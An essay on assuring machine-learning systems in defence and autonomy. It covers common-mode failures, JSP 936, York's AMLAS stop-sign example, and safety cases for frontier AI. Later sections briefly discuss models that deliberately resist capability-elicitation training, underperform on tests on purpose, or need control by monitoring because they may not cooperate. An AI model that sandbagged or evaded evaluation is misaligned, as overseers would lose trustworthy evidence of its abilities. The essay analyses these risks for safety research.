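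The list covers what a developer should discuss with a regulator, but not which answers are good enough. Ashmore and Sharp accepted that both sides need a detailed understanding of the technology, and that this is hard to get. With a commercial chip, the developer and the regulator may both know little about the design. Ashmore and Sharp also wanted several complete worked examples before anyone turned the topics into a formal recommendation.

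### Channels that fail together

Under the integration topic, Ashmore and Sharp suggest combining the recognition network with a much simpler channel that only detects objects. This offers some protection when nobody fully understands the chip. If the simpler channel detects something ahead that the network has missed, the vehicle can slow down even though the object has not been identified. Separate channels can also reveal tampering. The benefit depends on how independent the channels are, which was also the problem with using two classifiers trained on the same photographs.

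Aviation has long experience of this problem with conventional software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei in June 2020. All three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. They braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. No other problem of this type had been observed in more than 8.7 million flights with the software.

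Having different teams write the software does less to prevent common failures than one might expect. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and the programs shared more faults than independent mistakes would have produced. Boeing's separate teams, working on a predecessor of the 777's flight control system, asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Ashmore and colleagues found no preferred way to prevent common failures and no standard way to assess how much protection a design offers. They suggest combining methods, including different inputs, different designs, and restarting failed software.

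Their paper supports choosing a simple detector over a second neural network, although it is not about machine learning. A detector that did not learn from photographs cannot be affected by gaps in the first network's training photographs, but fog could still cause both to fail.

### What is harder in defence

Civilian developers face most of these problems too, but a military system has opponents who want it to fail. Stevens, Ashmore and colleagues (2019) observe in *Developing Critical Software in the Modern Threat Environment* that software once tended to fail because the environment produced an untested input, but people now cause failures on purpose, and a state can pay for an attack tailored to one organisation or country. Deliberate attacks undermine statistical evidence. In the earlier calculation, 300 correctly recognised signs put the miss rate below about 1%, but only if the signs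 were random draws. An opponent can look for the inputs the system still misses and use them every time.

Stevens and colleagues therefore want developers to consider safety, security and mission success together. The three can conflict. For example, a train's emergency brake should be as easy as possible to use, but a designer thinking only of security might protect it with two-factor authentication. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory booklet that names no author, warns of a related problem. If an autonomous system always gives way to others, an adversary could exploit this to stop it doing its job.

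Military buyers also depend on commercial parts. According to Dstl, it is difficult to get design information about hardware sold in large volumes, so engineers have to rely more on testing it from the outside. The results mainly support the combination of algorithm, data and hardware tested, and any change means testing again. Such tests are unlikely to find a hidden circuit that is activated by a special signal. Ashmore and Sharp consider it extremely difficult to keep such a circuit out of a commercial chip, and suggest designing the rest of the system so that it does not rely on the chip to protect secrets.

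Data on rare and dangerous conditions are also scarcer in defence, because peacetime trials cannot supply the data that war does. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that an agreement signed in August 2026 will let Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Somebody will still have to show that these data are relevant, in the 2019 survey's sense, to the places where British forces would use the systems.

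Dstl warns that without enough assurance, people may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, and miss valuable opportunities. For example, if a bomb-disposal robot is ready but nobody can show that it is, a soldier keeps doing the work. The risk of delay is a good reason to start collecting evidence early, though a rushed project could also use it to excuse a weak safety case.

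### Objectives, a booklet and templates

Some of this thinking appears in the Safety Critical Systems Club's first objectives for autonomous systems, known as SCSC-153, which Ashmore helped to write. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore, Banks et al., 2019), the club's working group looked at a learned computation from six angles: changes after release, training data, the task, the algorithm, the software and the hardware. The group issued the document as a "draft for discussion", based on theory and untested in practice.

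The 2020 revision added two higher levels, one covering how the surrounding design tolerates faults and the other covering what the whole machine should and should not do. Ashmore and Sharp later compared their eight hardware topics with this version and found that the topics corresponded to only two of its nineteen objectives for computations. By the next revision, members had applied the objectives to a number of projects, but the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) still did not consider them "proven through use". One objective is that the system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training. Some objectives use words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that they can apply in many industries, and each user has to justify an interpretation.

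Dstl's booklet covers similar topics for a wider readership and cites the 2019 lifecycle survey. Dstl warns that a team that finds no contrary evidence has probably not looked hard enough. It also says that the amount of assurance should depend on exposure, so a few machines used briefly may need less than thousands used for years. How much is enough for a given risk is "as yet, an unanswered question". If a team cannot make a convincing case for the AI, Dstl suggests that the team may have to build safety controls from conventional technology.

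Dstl also paid the London consultancy Adelard to write templates for safety arguments. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced five, covering safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. The templates include "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. Suppose a team claims that a sensor detects pedestrians reliably and cites a successful trial. A log of missed pedestrians would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. If the trial took place only in dry weather, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the claim might still be true but the trial would be weaker evidence for it. The team could then run trials in the rain or limit the claim to dry weather.

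Making doubts part of the argument is a practical answer to Haddon-Cave's complaint about self-fulfilling safety cases, because a reviewer can see whether anyone has dealt with them. Bloomfield and colleagues intended the templates to help people think, not as forms to fill in. A careless team could still list only the doubts it already knows how to answer.

### The Ministry of Defence's current rules

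The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to every defence project that includes AI. It still appears to be the current version, although the ministry promised a review at least every two years. The directive distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and has chapters on ethics, governance, human-AI teams, safety, suppliers and assurance. Its chapter on AI lifecycles runs from planning and requirements through data and model development to verification, use and modification. The 2019 survey covers similar stages, but so does much other guidance, so the similarity is not evidence that Ashmore influenced the directive.

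Whether a system complies depends on how it does its job, and the ministry does not publish a list of permitted and forbidden systems. The policy is based on meaningful human control, with whatever human involvement suits the context. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. By late 2025 each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

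The American think tank CSIS objects in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* that Britain still buys AI through a framework built for physical equipment. A model may pass its tests and fail six months into service because the data have changed or an adversary has adapted. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which leaves each project to decide how often to check. Yearly checks might be enough for software that sorts invoices, but much too infrequent for a drone whose opponents change tactics every week.

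The Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as the "principal policy framework" for the safe and responsible adoption of AI, and says it builds on existing systems for managing risk. The ministry does not expect everything to be in place immediately. It wants organisations to learn by doing, so that the rules do not hold back essential research and development.

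## York's method and safety cases for frontier AI, 2021 to 2026

Most defence guidance lists the topics to cover and leaves developers to build the argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) also provide an outline of the argument in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A team using their method starts with the hazards of the whole system and ends with a safety case for its ML component.

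Two of the six AMLAS authors, Calinescu and Paterson, had written the 2019 lifecycle survey with Ashmore while he was a fellow of the York programme that produced AMLAS. Ashmore is not an author of AMLAS himself, but he and Alec Banks commented on a draft of it. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 journal paper on AMLAS, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say that the survey "provided the initial basis" for the method.

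AMLAS clearly draws on the survey. Four of its six stages have the same names as the survey's four lifecycle stages. AMLAS cites the survey when it requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and again on robustness, data leakage and deployment. It is more selective about the survey's desiderata for the trained model. It makes performance and robustness compulsory, considers interpretability only where it affects safety, and treats reusability as a practical concern that must not compromise safety.

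### From a road hazard to a safety argument

The survey started from the requirements for a model. AMLAS adds two earlier stages that produce those requirements. Paterson and colleagues illustrate these stages with a camera-based detector that has to find stop signs for a self-driving car.

The team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and estimates how many stop signs the car will meet over that distance. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, and the car needs room to brake. Taking all this into account, the engineers arrive at three safety requirements for the detector:

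- It must detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers make sense only in the context of the whole car. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean an imaginary stop sign about every three seconds, so the car's decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes. Waiting prevents braking for stray errors, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause a false alarm in every frame. Similarly, if the team measures the 95% figure as an average over all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass.

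In the second stage, the team translates the safety requirements into measures that ML developers use. The example sets a minimum "mean average precision" of 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of predicted positions. A good result on one of these can hide a bad result on another, so the team has to show that a detector scoring 0.90 would also meet the three original requirements. The detector must reach that score in various levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. The levels in the example make 1,728 combinations, though some could not occur on a real road.

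Every stage leaves documents behind, and AMLAS specifies which claim each of them supports.

| Stage | What the team produces for the detector | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The three safety requirements, with descriptions of the car and its roads | The detector meets its safety requirements in this environment |
| Requirements | The minimum score and conditions, checked by experts or in simulation | The ML requirements express the safety requirements correctly |
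| Data management | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with a record of how the team made them | The data are good enough to build and test the model |
| Model learning | The chosen model, internal test results and a log of decisions | The model and the way the team developed it are suitable |
| Model verification | Results on images the developers never saw, and possibly proofs | The model meets each ML requirement on new inputs |
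| Model deployment | Tests on the car's own hardware, a list of assumptions and plans for monitoring | The detector still meets its safety requirements inside the car |

AMLAS joins these claims using argument patterns, which are diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. A reader can start at the top claim, that the detector meets its safety requirements, and follow one branch down to the claim that the data are complete. The evidence for that claim is a check that found too few images of heavy rain, after which the team added synthetic ones. A reviewer who doubts that the synthetic rain looks real can see which claim that doubt weakens.

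A reviewer could also question the example's data. The images come from Germany, and although the team removes the signs that Britain does not use, the remaining photographs still show German roads. This could matter if the model has learned the backgrounds. The team also merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data, which may be harmless for a stop-sign detector but would be a poor choice if the car had to respond differently to deer and ducks.

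During verification, a separate team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team keeps its images from the developers so that they cannot tune the model to them. The DeepCert tool can also calculate how much simulated fog the model tolerates. In an illustrative graph, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5. This result supports the safety case only if someone can show that the fog level stays below 0.5 in normal use. However, engineers can relate a fog level to the weather more easily than they can a limit on pixel changes.

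The whole argument depends on other engineers having identified the right hazards for the car. AMLAS states this assumption in the diagram and leaves its justification to the safety case for the complete vehicle.

### Where engineers have used it

By mid-2025 researchers had applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, automatic braking for pedestrians, a satellite-based wildfire alert and a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The prostate cancer tool was already in clinical trials and clinical use. Its deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had missed, in which the tool correctly found cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map. The team went back to its original hazard analysis, and returning to an earlier stage in this way is an expected part of AMLAS.

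Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability". They cite the braking study as independent, but York researchers took part in much of the other work. None of these examples shows that AMLAS made a system safer than another method would have. How to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data desiderata from a safety perspective were still open questions. The method is mainly for supervised learning, where people label the training examples. The 2025 paper says its primary concern is traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

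### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Ashmore appears to have made no public statement on large language models or frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Other researchers have written about safety cases for such models. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three co-authors compare an AI model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security firm can credibly vouch for its safety (deference). Arguments from control rely on monitoring or restricting a model that may not cooperate. Clymer and his co-authors expect developers to move through the four kinds of argument in this order as models grow more powerful, and eventually to defer to AI advisers with better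 judgement than human regulators.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case might contain for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. By the calculation used earlier for self-driving cars, establishing that figure from experience would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Clymer and his co-authors suggest 0.1% per deployment period as an example of an acceptable risk. If that period were a year, their limit would be 10,000 times looser. Both numbers are illustrations, but the gap between them shows how far the field was from an agreed standard in 2024.

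The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research area the same year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the institute's subsequent template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and its sketch of an argument from control. York's own proposal for AI in general, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole system. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. In the university's announcement, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, co-author John McDermid describes the argument as a step in consolidating AMLAS with York's guidance for complete autonomous systems.

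### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Inability is the simplest of the four arguments. Suppose a developer wants to show that a chatbot could not help a terrorist make a biological weapon. In Clymer's version, the developer has to establish six claims:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has listed ways in which the model could contribute to the harm if nobody restricted it, and has designed safe substitute tasks.
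2. A model that fails the substitute tasks could not carry out the real plans. One such task might be to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly.
3. The model fails these tasks even after developers have trained it on human demonstrations.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not acquire the ability during the period the safety case covers.
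6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers, or the model itself, would be.

Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will miss some plans. It will probably also miss the best "scaffolding", which is extra software that helps a model perform a task. They therefore want a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of the tasks, slightly better scaffolding is unlikely to make it dangerous.

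The weakest claim is probably that training would have revealed a hidden ability, because the margin of safety depends on it too. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the developers trained it badly. They may have used too few demonstrations, or the model may be able to solve the task in a way the demonstrations did not show. A sufficiently advanced model might also deliberately resist the training. In each case, its results on the easier tasks could be misleading as well, and the apparent margin might not exist.

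Even a sound version of the argument will hold only for a limited time. A model that could automate half the cognitive work in a major economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the list. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues judged that the models of the day were "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe, but models have improved so much since then that this judgement is little evidence about those of late 2026. For more dangerous systems, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, but they add that nobody yet knew how to assure such systems reliably.

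### What developers had adopted

Developers have mostly published safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to them. By October 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish one, and four had done so. A framework can form the basis of a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues point out that, besides following it, the developer would have to explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe to release.

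By March 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their frameworks. Developers also publish system cards, which report the risks they tested for and the safeguards they added. Feakins and colleagues regard the cards as useful material for a safety case, though the argument in them is often implicit. They found no established standards from which a frontier developer could derive safety requirements, as a car maker can from ISO 26262.

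### A road-sign detector and a frontier model

Since Ashmore has not made the comparison himself, the stop-sign detector can stand in for his approach.

| | Stop-sign detector | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One type of car on British roads | Almost any task, by anyone with an account |
| Training data | Images that people can sort by sign and weather | Web text on a scale that nobody can fully inspect |
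| Standard to meet | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Capability thresholds that call for more safeguards |
| Deliberate interference | People who alter signs or data | Such people, and possibly the model itself |
| Changes | Renewed checks whenever an update is installed | Further training, and better software built around the model |

Open-ended use is less of a problem for an inability argument than for an AMLAS safety case. The AMLAS case has to describe the roads because the detector is safe only on those roads. In an inability argument, the developer starts from a few catastrophic outcomes and claims that the model could not cause them in any realistic setting, so the developer doesn't need a complete list of uses. Open-ended use becomes a problem again when a developer admits that the model is capable of harm and argues that it will behave well. The tests then have to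 represent what users will do, and users together may try much harder to get round the safeguards than the testers did.

The differences in data and requirements are harder to overcome. A team can count its photographs of stop signs in heavy rain and take more. Feakins and colleagues consider it impossible to remove all information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from web-scale training data. Filtering can still reduce the risk, but a developer who relies on it has to argue about what remains without having read it. Capability thresholds determine when a developer should add safeguards, whereas the detector's 95% figure specifies how well the finished component has to work. A frontier safety case needs a figure or criterion for how well the safeguards have to work.

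All the evidence for the detector rests on the assumption that it will recognise a sign on the road because it recognised similar signs in testing. That assumption does not hold for a model that can recognise a test. The 2019 survey covers attackers who choose the inputs, but not a model that performs badly in tests on purpose. Making the test images or questions more realistic helps with such a model only if it removes the cues that reveal the test.

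Frequent updates look more manageable. In Buhl and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training that uses more than 10% of the original compute. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case. This is more practical than discarding all the evidence after every change, provided the forecast of a year's progress is roughly right.

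### Whether the older discipline transfers

Feakins and colleagues think much of it does, and that frontier researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the practice. They mainly complain that these researchers concentrate on the decision to release a model. Aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests before release are only part of the evidence. A frontier safety case should therefore also cover choices about training data, methods and company management. This is close to Ashmore's 2019 lifecycle approach, and would make the case depend less on whether a test can reveal a hidden ability.

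They also find technical faults, such as in the AI Security Institute's cyber template, which links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. Their criticism of Clymer's proposal that independent experts write a "risk case" against each safety case is less convincing. They object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that a second team looking for flaws would do any harm, and the ministry itself requires contractors to look for counter-evidence.

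Some AI safety researchers doubt that the method is worth adopting. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt believes that writing safety cases would harm how researchers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that developers could stop testing once they have one compelling case. The York reply is that developers preparing a proper safety case collect evidence about risks throughout development and keep the case under review until the system is retired. This answers the objection to the method as written, but it is less reassuring about how a company in a hurry would apply it, since the Nimrod's safety case had the same purpose on paper.

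Feakins and colleagues concede that formal proofs and many of the older numerical methods may not work for frontier models. They propose keeping the British test of gross disproportion for deciding when a risk is low enough. The test works for a stop-sign detector, whose worst accidents are terrible but limited. But they acknowledge that for a model with even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. No cost would then be grossly disproportionate, so a developer could never use the test to decide when to stop reducing the risk.
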